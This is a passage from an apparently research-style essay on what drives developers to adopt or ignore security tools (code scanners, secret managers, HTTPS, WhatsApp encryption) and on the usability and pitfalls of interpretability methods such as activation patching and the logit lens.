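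Wadhams and colleagues separate faults that toolmakers should correct from work that developers must do themselves. Toolmakers could write clearer messages, suggest fixes, and show results inside the programmer's editor, but many have not. In a thesis, *On Improving the Adoption, Usability, and Retention of Static Application Security Testing*, Wadhams (2024) summarizes other researchers' test of 46 scanners. More than half of the scanners gave warnings with too little detail, and more than three-quarters made poor suggestions for fixing the flaw.

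False alarms are harder to eliminate, because whether a warning matters often depends on facts about the project. Suppose a scanner warns that a program builds a database command from text supplied by another part of the system. This is harmless if the text always comes from a short fixed list, but dangerous if a stranger can type it in. If the scanner can't tell which, a developer has to investigate and add the harmless cases to an ignore list.

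A good interface can speed up this work. One developer in Johnson and colleagues' study was afraid to switch off a type of warning because he might forget to switch it on again. Another wanted to record his judgment on each warning, for example that it was harmless now but might matter later. But somebody still has to judge the warnings, and only 69% of the German users said they could tell which were real. To help improve the results, 83% would mark false alarms and 61% would write their own rules, though only 35% had ever written one.

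Wadhams also tried a remedy at one organization. A script ran the scanner every night, or whenever a developer proposed a change, and filed each finding in the system where the team already tracked its work. Developers said this made them more willing to use the scanner, which is encouraging but doesn't show that they used it more.

Toolmakers can also misjudge why engineers avoid their tools. In *From Technical Excellence to Practical Adoption*, Shahedi, Khouzam and colleagues (2025) describe a year spent working with the telecommunications company Ericsson to build a tool that analyzes traces, which are detailed records of what a computer system does while it runs. Engineers could collect traces easily enough but struggled to interpret them, to fit the analysis into their work, and to trust results they couldn't check. Experts spotted problems that other engineers missed in the same charts.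 The researchers had expected the obstacles to be complexity and too much manual work.

This was a performance tool, not a security tool, but interpretability tools may pose the same difficulty. A library can make a model's activations easy to record without making them easier to understand.

### Colleagues and company rules

Xiao, Witschey and Murphy-Hill looked at the people around the developer, rather than at the tool or the developer alone. They drew on diffusion of innovations, a theory Everett Rogers first developed to explain why farmers adopted new kinds of corn. In that theory, a security tool is a preventive innovation, because its benefit is that something bad does not happen. Such innovations spread slowly because the benefit is hard to see. When a colleague uses a scanner to find a real flaw, that may be the best evidence a developer ever gets that the scanner is useful.

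The researchers first interviewed 42 professional developers. Everyone whose employer required security tools said they used them. Some of the others saw no need for the tools because only trusted people would use their software.

Witschey and colleagues then turned the interview findings into a survey. Respondents rated statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and said whether they used security tools. For each statement, the researchers fitted a logistic regression:

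log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *bx*

Here *p* is the probability that a person uses security tools at least occasionally, and *x* is that person's agreement with the statement. The odds of use are *p*/(1 − *p*), and each extra point of agreement multiplies them by *e*ᵇ, the odds ratio. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no relationship between agreement and use.

| Statement | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| I have seen what others do using security tools | 4.46 |
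| My superiors expect me to use security tools | 4.37 |
| Using security tools is or would be cost-effective | 3.95 |
| Using security tools makes or would make my job easier | 3.62 |
| Colleagues who use security tools have more prestige | 3.16 |
| Security tools present their analyses in understandable ways | 1.96 |
| I work on software for which security is very important | 1.49 |

If half the people in one group use security tools, the model predicts that 82% use them in a group whose members agree one point more strongly that they have seen others use the tools. The predicted share is 66% for a one-point difference in agreement that the tools' output is understandable, and 60% for the same difference in agreement that security is important.

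The researchers also put all the statements into one model and removed those that added little. Seeing what others do remained the strongest predictor, with an odds ratio of 3.69, while the statement about understandable output was among those removed.

How the researchers recruited respondents weakens the case that companies should worry more about whether developers see others using security tools than about the tools' interfaces. In their first round, at 14 companies, only 64 of 194 people used security tools even occasionally. To reach more users, they then surveyed five mailing lists for people who use such tools, and 59 of the 61 respondents they kept were users. People who join these lists have presumably seen what others do with the tools. They could account for up to 61 of the 141 answers to that statement, so mixing the two groups may have created part of the association. Witschey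 and colleagues acknowledge that the groups may differ in ways they did not measure.

Cause and effect could also run the other way. Users were more likely than non-users to agree that the inner workings of security tools are complex. They probably noticed this complexity after they started using the tools, rather than being attracted by it. People may likewise notice what their colleagues do with a tool once they use it themselves.

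The evidence on company policy is easier to interpret because an instruction to use a tool normally comes before its use, and the interviews agree with the survey. Still, a required tool can run without anybody paying attention to it. One executive told Piskachev and colleagues that teams liked the graphics in free tools, but that nobody interpreted the numbers.

Money did not seem to be the main obstacle in Germany. Piskachev and colleagues interviewed 17 executives and product owners, and only one reported having no budget for commercial scanners. Most said their developers rarely asked for one. One executive suggested that this was because someone who spends 6,000 euros on a tool will later have to show what they did with it, whereas few people ask about a free one. Responsibility was also often unclear. In the survey, 64% of those who answered had no clear process for checking the security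 of finished code.

### New users of secret-management tools

Secret-management tools are a good test of whether developers leave security tools unused because they are too hard to use, since earlier studies found that developers wanted these tools but struggled to set them up. A "secret" is a password or access key that a program needs, such as one for a company database. Developers often write secrets directly into the code, where anyone with a copy of the code can read them. A secret-management tool stores them elsewhere and passes them to the program only when it starts.

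In *It Should Be Easy but* (2025), Neil, Mungara and colleagues watched 21 computer science master's students each use one of three secret-management tools: Doppler, HCP Vault Secrets or Infisical. All but one had handled secrets for an employer. The first task was to move a secret out of a Python file, store it, and retrieve it with a typed command. The second was to pass it to a small Python program. The students had 30 minutes for each task and could read the documentation and search the web, but could not use AI assistants.

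| | Store and retrieve the secret | Pass it to the program |
|---|---|---|
| Finished in time | 21 of 21 | 18 of 21 |
| Average time (failures counted as 30 minutes) | 11 min 8 s | 16 min 18 s |
| Consulted outside sources | 2 | 12 |
| Tried a workaround | 7 | 14 |

The second task took longer even though it needed only one command. In Doppler, for example, it looks like this:

```
doppler run -- python3 program.py
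```

Everything after the two dashes is the command that normally starts the program. Seventeen students said the documentation for this command made the task harder. Doppler's guide used `npm start`, which starts a JavaScript project, and one student did not realize it was only an example. HCP Vault Secrets did have a Python example, but it was on the web dashboard, where students did not expect instructions. Students generally liked the tools' screens and features, so the documentation needed the most work.

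A missing example doesn't fully explain the results, however. Infisical's documentation had no Python example, yet its users had the shortest median time on the second task, at about 5 minutes, compared with 17 for HCP Vault Secrets and 23 for Doppler. But two of the three failures occurred with Infisical. With only seven students per tool, these differences could easily be due to chance.

The study shows that people with relevant experience can spend half an hour on a one-line command. It does not show that they would have given up on the tool, because the researchers had chosen it for them and were paying them. Most eventually succeeded, and a developer who badly wanted the tool would probably accept the delay, though one who was unsure might not. An AI assistant could have supplied the missing example in seconds, so this obstacle is probably smaller now.

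### Experts who know the danger

Developers may neglect security tools because they don't understand the threat. People who write cryptographic libraries are a good test of this idea, since they know far more about attacks than most programmers. One threat they face is the timing attack, in which an attacker learns a secret by measuring how long a computation takes.

Suppose a program compares a secret code with a guess, one byte at a time:

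```python
# Stops at the first difference, so the time depends on the secret
for a, b in zip(secret, guess):
    if a != b:
        return False
return True

# Always looks at every byte
difference = 0
for a, b in zip(secret, guess):
    difference |= a ^ b
return difference == 0
```

The first version takes slightly longer when more of the guess's opening bytes are correct. An attacker who can measure this precisely can find the bytes one by one. For a 16-byte secret, that takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses instead of up to 256¹⁶. The second version does the same amount of work for every guess. Programmers call such code constant-time because neither its execution path nor the memory addresses it reads depend on the secret.

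Tools have been able to check for this since at least 2010. Some run the program, track every value derived from the secret, and report any branch or memory access that depends on one.

*They're not that hard to mitigate* (Jancar, Fourné and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 44 developers of 27 prominent open-source cryptographic libraries. The developers knew about timing attacks and how much damage they could do. Yet they did not routinely use tools that check code for timing leaks, and they often put other work first because they expected protecting their code to take a great deal of time. Unlike most participants in the PGP study, they understood the basic concepts, so ignorance cannot explain why they left the tools unused.

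Less specialized developers show a weaker version of the same pattern. In *Worrisome Patterns in Developers*, Hazhirpasand, Nierstrasz and Ghafari (2021) surveyed 97 people who had used cryptography in open-source projects. When asked how they evaluated cryptographic code, 28% of those who rated themselves very knowledgeable (about five of 18) mentioned static analysis tools, compared with 5% of the least knowledgeable (about one of 21). Knowledge may help, but both groups were small, and most people in even the most knowledgeable group did not mention using the tools.

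The experts need the tools because careful programming isn't enough. A compiler translates source code into instructions for the processor, rearranging the code to run faster. Schneider, Lain and Puddu (2024) found in *Breaking Bad* that compilers had put secret-dependent operations back into some of the most respected cryptographic libraries, even where the source code had been formally verified to be free of such operations. A developer therefore has to check the compiled program as well.

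Another possibility is that the tools don't help enough. *A Systematic Evaluation of Automated Tools for Side-Channel Vulnerabilities Detection* (Geimer, Vergnolle and colleagues, 2023) found that existing tools could miss real vulnerabilities, for instance because they did not support some of the processor instructions that fast cryptographic code uses. Experts who suspect this have some reason not to spend time on the tools.

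The tools are also hard to use. Developers commonly complained that they were "not really usable by mere mortals yet", and Fourné, De Almeida Braga and colleagues (2024) tested that complaint in *These results must be false*. They gave 24 graduate and postgraduate students tasks meant to resemble library developers' work, using six of the tools. All six had usability problems that kept participants from using them effectively. The researchers recommended simple installation, better documentation, examples that are easy to adapt, and output that clearly identifies the leak. They also wrote documentation, examples and installation scripts.

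This result supports the first explanation, that the tool is hard to use, but it comes from students. An experienced library developer might get past an awkward installation and still decide that the tool's output was not worth the time. To tell which reason applies, someone would have to give library developers an easier version and see whether they kept using it.

Like the cryptographers, the specialists and lab engineers who might use interpretability tools understand the subject and could work through a difficult setup. If they leave a tool unused, a course on why it matters is unlikely to change much.

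### How strong is the evidence for each cause?

None of these studies gave comparable teams different versions of a tool and counted who was still using it months later. Interviews reveal the reasons people notice and are willing to give, and the answers also depend on the questions. Nguyen Quang Do, Wright and Ali (2020) observe in *Why Do Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools?* that earlier research had concentrated on usability problems, so these were bound to dominate the findings. A survey can show that a reason and a behavior are correlated across many people, but usually not which came first.

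Several obstacles may also have to be removed together before developers use a tool. Larios-Vargas, Elazhary and colleagues (2022) interviewed 28 software practitioners for *DASP*, using a model in which people act only if they have the capability, opportunity and motivation. If this is right, a clearer interface may not help a team that has no time to use the tool, even though the old interface was an obstacle.

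With those limits, the causes rank roughly as follows, from the best supported to the least:

1. **Setup, documentation and unclear results.** Researchers watched people struggle with these in several studies, so the cost is not just a matter of opinion. How many developers abandon a tool because of it is unknown.
2. **Company policy.** Interviews and a survey both link it to use, and the instruction normally comes first. But the evidence is self-reported, and it says little about whether people act on the results.
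3. **False alarms.** Developers and researchers complain about them more than almost anything else. Yet many people who report them continue to use the tools.
4. **The example of colleagues.** This has the largest odds ratio, but the mixed sample and the possibility of reverse causation make it hard to interpret.
5. **Ignorance or lack of concern.** It cannot explain the cryptographers' behavior, and concern about security was only weakly related to use in the survey. It may matter more among developers who have never heard of the tools, whom these studies mostly missed.

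The top two reasons are close, and a good experiment could reverse their order. Some large companies have come nearer to running one by changing how they deliver scanners to their developers and recording what the developers did.

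## What made some security tools spread?

Developers at Google and Facebook mostly ignored their company's code scanners at first, but each company later got them to fix thousands of the flaws its scanners found. Encryption also became normal on the web and in messaging apps during the 2010s, while encrypted email stayed rare. The changes shortly before each tool spread probably indicate what had kept people from using it, although several things often changed at once.

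### Code scanners at Google and Facebook

Google started with FindBugs, a scanner for Java programs. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) describes three failed attempts to get engineers to use it. From 2006 the scanner ran every night over all of Google's code and listed its findings on an internal web page. It found hundreds of bugs, but few engineers visited the page. A small team then began sorting the warnings by hand and filing reports on the important ones. In one week in May 2009, hundreds of engineers reviewed 3,954 warnings. They filed reports on 44% of the warnings but fixed only 16%, because many of the bugs were real but too minor to bother with.

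On its third attempt, the team moved the warnings into code review, where a colleague checks each proposed change before it is added to the shared code. This failed too, and Google dropped the system in 2011. False alarms had made engineers lose confidence in it. Engineers could also choose which warnings to see, so two people working on the same project might see different results.

Its successor, Tricorder, also shows warnings during code review, but it limits unhelpful ones. Each warning has a "Please fix" button and a "Not useful" button. If "Not useful" clicks on a check exceed 10%, the Tricorder team turns the check off until its author improves it. Google counts a correct warning as a false alarm if the developer doesn't understand it and does nothing.

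One check, for example, warned engineers that they had passed the wrong number of arguments to a text-formatting function. About once a week, somebody complained that the check was wrong, but it was right every time. The function accepted only the placeholder `%s`, and the engineers had used others. The team explained this in the warning, and the complaints stopped.

By January 2018, Google's Tricorder was analyzing about 50,000 proposed code changes a day. Reviewers clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day, while "Not useful" got about 250 clicks a day. Most of Google's software engineers used the company's scanners daily, usually without orders from management. FindBugs was still available as a separate program, but few engineers ran it.

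Facebook came closer to an experiment with its scanner, Infer. At first Infer ran overnight, and the team assigned 20 to 30 of its reports to the developers who seemed best able to fix the problems. Almost nobody acted on the reports. When the team ran the same analysis during code review, developers fixed more than 70% of the reported problems, even though the false alarm rate, which the team put at under 20%, had not changed. Developers explained that switching from their current work to an unrelated problem took effort, and that warnings about old code were often irrelevant to them.

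The two sets of warnings were not quite comparable, however. The overnight list covered code already in use, while the warnings in code review covered problems a developer had just introduced. Testing or complaints have often already exposed the serious flaws in old code. Sadowski and colleagues found the same pattern in a survey of Google's engineers, who considered 74% of the flaws caught while they were building a program to be real problems, but only 21% of those found in code already checked in. So part of Infer's improvement may have come from reporting bugs that mattered more.

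Timing seems to matter a great deal, but Google's third attempt shows that good timing isn't enough if a tool is noisy. We can't tell how much each of Google's later changes contributed, because Tricorder combined less noise, suggested fixes and consistent results for each project.

Facebook accepts more false alarms when a flaw could endanger security or privacy. It sends those warnings to a security engineer on duty, who can comment on the proposed change. An AI company could similarly have specialists review uncertain alarms from a probe before they reach product developers.

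### Encryption on the web

HTTPS is the encrypted version of the protocol that browsers use to load web pages. It has always been easy for visitors, because the browser does everything. The difficult part was for the people who ran websites, since each site needs a certificate from an authority that browsers trust. Aas, Barnes and colleagues (2019), in *Let’s Encrypt*, describe what a site's operator used to have to do:

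1. Realize that the site needed a certificate, and choose a seller. The five largest charged an average of $178 a year for a single site.
2. Generate a key pair and a formal request, using obscure typed commands.
3. Prove control of the site's name, pay, and wait, sometimes for days.
4. Install the certificate and set up the server to use it, which often took more than an hour.
5. Repeat all this when the certificate expired, usually after about a year.

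Mayer, Krombholz and colleagues noted in *Securing the Internet, One HTTP 200 OK at a Time* that even experienced administrators can find it hard to set up HTTPS securely. Aas and colleagues reported that in 2013 only 45% of certificates on web servers were configured correctly, and about 20% expired before anyone renewed them.

In December 2015 a nonprofit opened Let's Encrypt, which issues certificates free of charge and without human involvement. A program on the web server asks for a certificate. Let's Encrypt responds with a test that only somebody in control of the site should be able to pass, such as putting a particular file at a particular address. If the file is there, Let's Encrypt issues the certificate, and the program installs it and later renews it. With a program called Certbot, the operator may need only one command:

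```
certbot --nginx -d example.com
```

Here `nginx` is the web server software and `example.com` is the site's name. The certificates last only 90 days, partly to encourage people to automate renewal, since few want to do it by hand every three months.

Many site owners don't even need this command. By 2019 about 200 hosting companies, including Squarespace and WordPress, had built Let's Encrypt into their services. Some encrypted every customer's site automatically, so a small business could get HTTPS without knowing what a certificate was.

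Aas and colleagues argue that the low price and the automation depended on each other. Let's Encrypt can afford to give away millions of certificates only because no employee has to handle them, and a hosting company could hardly request one for every customer if it had to pay each time. Another certificate authority had offered free certificates for non-commercial sites since 2011, but it hadn't fully automated the process and charged for canceling them.

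The certificates also had to work in existing browsers. Let's Encrypt arranged for an established authority to vouch for it, so nearly every browser accepted its certificates from the start. No major browser supported DANE, a 2012 standard that would also have let sites prove their identity for free. Sites therefore had little reason to adopt it, and browser makers had little reason to support a standard that few sites used.

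*HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of Chrome page visits using HTTPS rose from 30–45% in 2015, depending on the operating system, to 95–99% around 2020. For Firefox, the Internet Security Research Group (2025), which runs Let's Encrypt, reports a worldwide rise from below 30% to about 80%, though its *2025 ISRG Annual Report* puts the starting point at 39%.

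Let's Encrypt cannot have produced most of that increase directly. In September 2019, its certificates secured only 3.7% of new encrypted connections in Firefox's test version. Popular sites account for most web traffic, and they mostly got their certificates from other authorities. Aas and colleagues also followed about 141,000 sites that stayed among the million most popular from 2015 to 2019. The number without encryption fell from 62,142 to 20,362, a drop of 41,780. Only 30,229 of the sites used Let's Encrypt at the end, so at least 11,551 others must have started encrypting with a different authority's certificate.

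Let's Encrypt had a much larger effect on small sites, which had been the least likely to use HTTPS. By January 2019, it had more valid certificates in use than all other authorities combined. So it can explain much of the growth in encrypted *sites* but much less of the growth in encrypted *visits*.

The big sites had other reasons to switch to HTTPS. Google (2014) announced that its search engine would rank encrypted sites slightly higher, although at first this affected fewer than 1% of searches. In 2018 Chrome began to label all unencrypted pages "Not Secure". *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (Felt, Barnes and colleagues) also mentions years of outreach and new tools for developers. Since these efforts overlapped, the overall figures cannot show how much each contributed.

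A White House policy required US federal agencies to use HTTPS, and 18F (2017), a government technology office, found that the share of agency websites using it rose from a clear minority to a clear majority. Agencies overtook the private sector. The policy is the most likely reason, since private companies had access to the same free certificates and faced the same browser warnings.

Progress toward encrypting web traffic in Chrome has largely stopped since about 2020. Much of the remaining unencrypted traffic goes to private addresses, such as a home router's settings page, for which certificates are still hard to get. But Thompson and colleagues contacted companies responsible for many of the other unencrypted visits and found that switching was often not especially hard. It "simply has not received attention". This is the third explanation, that people have no reason or time to use the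 tool, and it still applied after the tool had become free and easy to use.

Google has responded with more pressure. DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026), in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*, point out that people can overlook a "Not Secure" label, and that it appears only after their data is exposed. Since October 2026, Chrome has therefore required every user's permission before opening an unencrypted public site. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) adds a deadline of March 15, 2027. After that date, visitors will see a full-page warning if a site's certificate depends on a type of authority key that Chrome no longer trusts.

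Such warnings would have been too frequent to tolerate in 2015, when more than half of page visits were unencrypted. In a trial of the new setting, the typical user saw fewer than one a week. Making HTTPS easier therefore made stronger pressure possible, which is another reason not to assign each cause a fixed share of the credit. AI companies that want to require a safety tool may likewise have to make it easy first.

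### Messengers that encrypt by default

WhatsApp changed even more abruptly. Before late 2014 it had no end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender's and recipient's devices read a message. By April 2016 it had turned the encryption on for all of its more than one billion users.

WhatsApp's users did not have to learn anything to encrypt their messages. The app on each phone generates the keys and sends the public one to WhatsApp's server. When Alice writes to Bob, her app fetches Bob's public key from the server and encrypts the message with it. Users can't make the most common mistake in the PGP study, because they never choose which key to use.

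But Alice now relies on the server to provide the right key. A malicious or hacked server could give her its own key, decrypt her message, and encrypt it again for Bob, and neither of them would notice. To rule this out, they can compare a 60-digit number in their apps or scan a code from each other's screens, but few people do.

*Is that you, Alice?* (Vaziripour, Wu and colleagues, 2017) tested how well 36 pairs of participants could manage this check in WhatsApp, Viber or Facebook Messenger. After hearing only about possible threats, 14% of participants found and completed the check. After the researchers also explained why it was important, 79% did, but it took a long time. Participants were in a laboratory and knew the study was about security, so the rate in ordinary life is probably lower.

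WhatsApp's designers mostly dropped one of PGP's hardest tasks, checking other people's keys, rather than solving it. This was a reasonable trade for most users, since encryption with unchecked keys still protects them from anyone who only records their traffic. In 2023 WhatsApp began publishing a log of its users' keys that outsiders can audit and the app can use to check keys automatically. This makes it harder for the server to hand out a false key unnoticed, without requiring users to compare numbers.

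Of the three cases, WhatsApp shows the effect of a default most clearly, because the same people used the same app before and after encryption became the default. Still, the default would not have worked without automatic keys, and both were possible because one company controlled the app at each end of the conversation, which is not true of email. We can also infer little from the change about how much people wanted encryption, since they were already using WhatsApp to talk to their friends.

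People who still have a choice may not use a tool even when it is installed for them. *We're on the Same Page* (2015) describes interviews at an activist organization that had decided it needed encrypted email and had its IT staff set up the software. Some people there still did not plan to use it regularly, because of usability concerns and social factors.

| What changed | Web encryption | WhatsApp | Code scanners |
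|---|---|---|---|
| Interface | One command, or none | No keys to handle | Clearer messages and suggested fixes |
| Price | From about $178 a year to free | No important change | No important change |
| Default | Some hosting companies encrypt every site | On for everyone | On for every code review |
| Workflow | Renewal became automatic | Stayed the same | Warnings moved into code review |
| Outside pressure | Browser warnings, search ranking, a government rule | Public concern about surveillance after 2013 | Little; Google rarely required use |

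In all three cases, somebody other than the user did the setup. A hosting company, a messaging company or an internal tools team did it once for thousands or millions of people. An AI company that runs models for customers could likewise turn on a probe for every customer.

### How far automation can go

Automation could protect more people than Whitten and Tygar expected. They thought it could offer only a limited remedy for problems like PGP's, but software turned out to be able to generate keys, exchange them and renew certificates on its own. Those jobs had kept many people from using encryption.

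Hiding more of the mechanism doesn't necessarily help. *Helping Johnny Understand and Avoid Mistakes* (Ruoti, Andersen and colleagues, 2015) tested two versions of an encryption tool for Gmail on 51 people, mostly students. In the automatic version, one click encrypted and sent a message. In the manual version, the first click turned the message into visibly scrambled text, and a second click sent it. Both versions handled the keys automatically.

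| | Automatic (27 people) | Manual (24 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Usability score out of 100 | 79.1 | 81.1 |
| Knew who could read an encrypted message | 85% | 83% |

The difference in usability could easily be due to chance. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the published figures runs from about 3 points in favor of the automatic version to 7 points in favor of the manual one, so hiding the scrambled text is unlikely to make the tool much easier to use.

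The study was too small to settle whether either version led to better understanding or fewer mistakes. Participants sent sensitive information unencrypted in only 6 of 306 tasks, and Ruoti and colleagues calculated that they would have needed 774 people to detect a 10% difference.

The researchers had also added features to show users what automation hid. Users of an earlier version had found encryption so quick that they doubted it had happened. Both new versions therefore paused for 1.5 seconds per recipient, displayed a message such as "Encrypting for bob@gmail.com", and included short tutorials. A tool can automate the work and still show people what it is doing.

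Whitten and Tygar were right about decisions that depend on what the user means or wants. Let's Encrypt checks only that an applicant controls a site's name, so a scammer who registers a name that looks like a bank's can get a valid certificate for it. Some other certificates also require a check of the organization's legal identity, but people must submit and verify documents for this. Aas and colleagues cite research that found visitors did not notice or understand the difference between the two kinds of certificate.

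By some measures, more than half of phishing sites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords, used HTTPS by 2019. HTTPS keeps the connection to such a site private, but visitors still have to notice that they are on the wrong site. Browser makers worried that people would take the symbol for a secure connection to mean that the site itself was trustworthy, and began to mark unencrypted pages as unsafe instead. Developers could similarly assume that a guardrail that is on by default covers every risk in their product.

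## How hard are interpretability tools to use and to read correctly?

Interpretability tools leave many decisions to the user, whereas WhatsApp and Let's Encrypt make nearly every decision for the user. We can see this in a small experiment to find out where a language model gets the answer "Rome" when it completes the sentence "The Colosseum is in the city of".

### One experiment, step by step

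At its last layer, a language model multiplies the activation by a large matrix. This gives every token in the model's vocabulary a score, called a logit, and tokens with higher logits are more likely to come next. The logit lens applies the same matrix *W* to the activation *h* from an earlier layer:

logits = *W* · *h*

(This leaves out a rescaling step.) The result approximates what the model would output if it stopped at that layer.

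*PatchLens* demonstrates the method on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model whose weights are public. When the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", the logit lens at layer 20, over the word "Tower", ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. Information about France is therefore present at that point. But the model may not use it, because later layers can overwrite it. Activation patching tests whether the model does use it:

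1. Run the Eiffel Tower prompt and save the layer-20 activation at "Tower".
2. Run "The Colosseum is in the city of" and check that the model answers "Rome".
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but replace the layer-20 activation at "um", the last piece of "Colosseum", with the saved one.
4. See whether the answer has changed.

It has: the model now answers "Paris". Often a patch changes the answer only partly, so researchers need a measure. A common one starts from the difference *D* between the logits of "Paris" and "Rome":

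effect = (*D*_patched − *D*_Colosseum) / (*D*_Eiffel − *D*_Colosseum)

An effect of 0 means the patch did not change *D*, and an effect of 1 means the model favors Paris as strongly as it did in the Eiffel Tower run. If *D* is 4 in the Eiffel Tower run, −4 in the Colosseum run and 2 after the patch, the effect is (2 + 4)/(4 + 4) = 0.75.

One successful patch shows only that this activation was enough to change this answer for this pair of prompts. The model may hold the same information elsewhere. Researchers therefore patch each layer and position in turn and repeat the experiment with other prompts. This model has 80 layers and the sentence has about ten tokens, so a full sweep takes roughly 800 patches for a single pair.

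### What can go wrong

The engineer has to make at least six choices, and a bad one rarely causes an error message.

| Choice | Reasonable option here | What a bad choice can do |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The one you need to understand | The result may not hold for the model in your product |
| Prompt pair | Same wording, different landmark, same number of tokens | You trace something other than the landmark |
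| Position | The last piece of the landmark's name | The patch does nothing, and you conclude that the information isn't there |
| Layer | Each layer separately | A late patch comes after the model has moved the information; patching several layers at once exaggerates the effect |
| Direction of copying | Both directions | You miss parts of the model that matter |
| Measure | Difference between two logits | You miss parts that push against the right answer |

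The prompt pair determines what an activation patching experiment tests. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give the example of patching between an English prompt about the Colosseum and an Italian one, which would show where the model stores the language of the sentence. Changing "city" to "country" instead would show where the model selects which fact about the Colosseum to recall. All of these experiments produce similar-looking charts.

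Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, measured how much such choices matter. Earlier researchers had disrupted the landmark's name with random noise, then restored activations from the undisturbed run to see which ones brought back the right answer. In GPT-2 XL, the restoration effect had shown a clear peak around layer 16. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the landmark's name with another's instead of adding noise, the peak almost disappeared.

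The choice of measure could even reverse which tokens an engineer would judge more important. With noise, Zhang and Nanda found that restoring the last token of the landmark's name had 1.74 times the effect of restoring its middle tokens when they measured the probability of the right answer, but only 0.77 times the effect when they measured the difference between logits.

Probability can also hide results because it can't fall below zero. In another task, the model had to complete text such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". Some components of the model make the right answer, "Mary", less likely. But after the researchers changed the prompt, the model gave the original name an average probability of only 3%, so no patch could lower that average by more than 3 percentage points. Patching one component lowered it by 2.2 points, which was too close to the ordinary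 variation between components to stand out. The component did stand out when the researchers measured the difference between logits instead.

The direction of copying matters because parts of a model can depend on or replace one another. Suppose two parts, A and B, contribute to an answer, and the engineer patches one at a time:

| | Copy from a working run into a failing one | Copy from a failing run into a working one |
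|---|---|---|
| The model needs both A and B | Neither restores the answer, so both look unimportant | Either one breaks the answer, so both show up |
| Either A or B is enough | Either one restores the answer, so both show up | Neither breaks the answer, so both look unimportant |

Real models have backup components that compensate when another component is disabled. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backups made up for about 70% of what the disabled component had contributed, so it looked much less important than it was.

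A library could make some of these choices for its users, as Fernet does with the encryption mode. *reward-lens* (2026) does this for reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. Each item of training data already contains a preferred and a rejected answer, so the library uses those two answers as the pair. It also has a default direction of copying and guidance on when to change it. Most other questions have no ready-made pair, and the right one depends on what the engineer wants to know.

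Even with careful choices, results can be unstable. Researchers often use patching to find a circuit, the set of components responsible for some behavior. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) reports that small changes to the data or settings yield very different circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) also notes that the way researchers disrupt an activation may change the circuit they find for the same model and task. Some of the difficulty therefore comes from the method, and a better interface would not remove it.

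### What the libraries demand

Running this experiment outside PatchLens requires writing code, usually with the TransformerLens or NNsight library. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Wallace and Bau, 2024) describes NNsight and the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that lets researchers run large models remotely on shared computers.

| Tool | What the user must know | What the user must have |
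|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | Python, and how programmers build language models in PyTorch, a standard machine learning toolkit | A computer that can run the model, and a version of the model that somebody has adapted by hand |
| NNsight | The same, plus the names each model uses for its own parts | A computer that can run the model, or a remote service |
| NDIF | Everything NNsight requires | An access key, and a model that the service hosts |

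NDIF spares its users the large cost of hardware for running big models. A similar European service needed five graphics cards with 48 GB of memory each to run a 70-billion-parameter model. But NDIF's users still have to write code, and they depend on software that other people keep changing.

Dumas describes an update that caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments. It affected the Hugging Face library, from which NNsight takes its models. A line like this one shows how that can happen:

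```python
# Meant to read the activation at position 5 in layer 20
model.model.layers[20].output[0][:, 5]
```

Before version 4.54, a layer of a Llama model returned a package whose first item was the table of activations. `[0]` took the table out of the package, and `[:, 5]` selected position 5. The layer now returns the table itself, so `[0]` selects the first prompt and `[:, 5]` takes a single number from every token's activation. The line runs in both versions, just as Amazon's code ran after its developers set cURL's option to "true".

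Dumas's library, nnterp, uses one set of names for 16 model families and tests each model when it loads. Those tests detected the change on the day it appeared. They check, for example, that activations have the expected shape and that interventions affect the output, but not whether the user has chosen a sensible prompt pair.

Specialists seem to cope with the libraries. In *eDIF*, Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues (2025) gave 16 interpretability researchers about six weeks of access to the European service through NNsight. Participants rated its ease of use at 4.2 out of 5, although some downloads took up to 30 minutes and runs sometimes stopped before finishing. They liked the idea of no-code tools but worried that hiding the complexity could make results harder to interpret and reproduce.

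These ratings are probably too favorable. Heithoff and colleagues picked people with proven expertise from 29 applicants, and they acknowledge that relatively few gave feedback. The percentages they report are consistent with only six respondents.

### Can beginners do it?

The PatchLens team started with a workshop for 13 philosophy graduate students with no background in machine learning research. The students used the logit lens through a Python notebook. Nine of the ten who finished found something that looked interesting. One typed "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:" and saw "steward" rank high in the middle layers, though the model's final prediction was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". But the student wasn't sure how to draw a general conclusion from this.

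The team concluded that the barrier was designing an experiment, rather than the technique itself. Students could easily pose a question and try one prompt, but they struggled to plan a series of prompts that would answer it. One student produced more charts than they could look at. The code also made the work harder, because even a simple question required several function calls. Engineers would find the code easier, but they could know Python and still not know how to design a controlled comparison.

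PatchLens requires no coding and shows each layer's activation as readable words. In a pilot with ten more philosophy students, two lost confidence in it after a stray space at the end of a prompt produced misleading results. The team then changed the software to remove such spaces automatically, a small example of misuse-resistant design.

The main study compared PatchLens with Transformer Explainer, a popular interactive diagram of how a language model is built. The team randomly assigned 61 people without formal training in AI to one of the two.

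| | PatchLens (32 people) | Transformer Explainer (29 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote at least one prompt from scratch | 21 | 1 |
| Average score on a 13-question test | 7.4 | 8.7 |
| Median mental demand (0 to 10) | 7 | 8 |

The test result is inconclusive because the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.8 fewer correct answers with PatchLens to 0.3 more. Transformer Explainer may well have taught people more. The difference in prompts is too large to be due to chance, but the tools' designs partly explain it. PatchLens shows nothing until the user runs a prompt, and its tutorial offered question forms that people could reuse.

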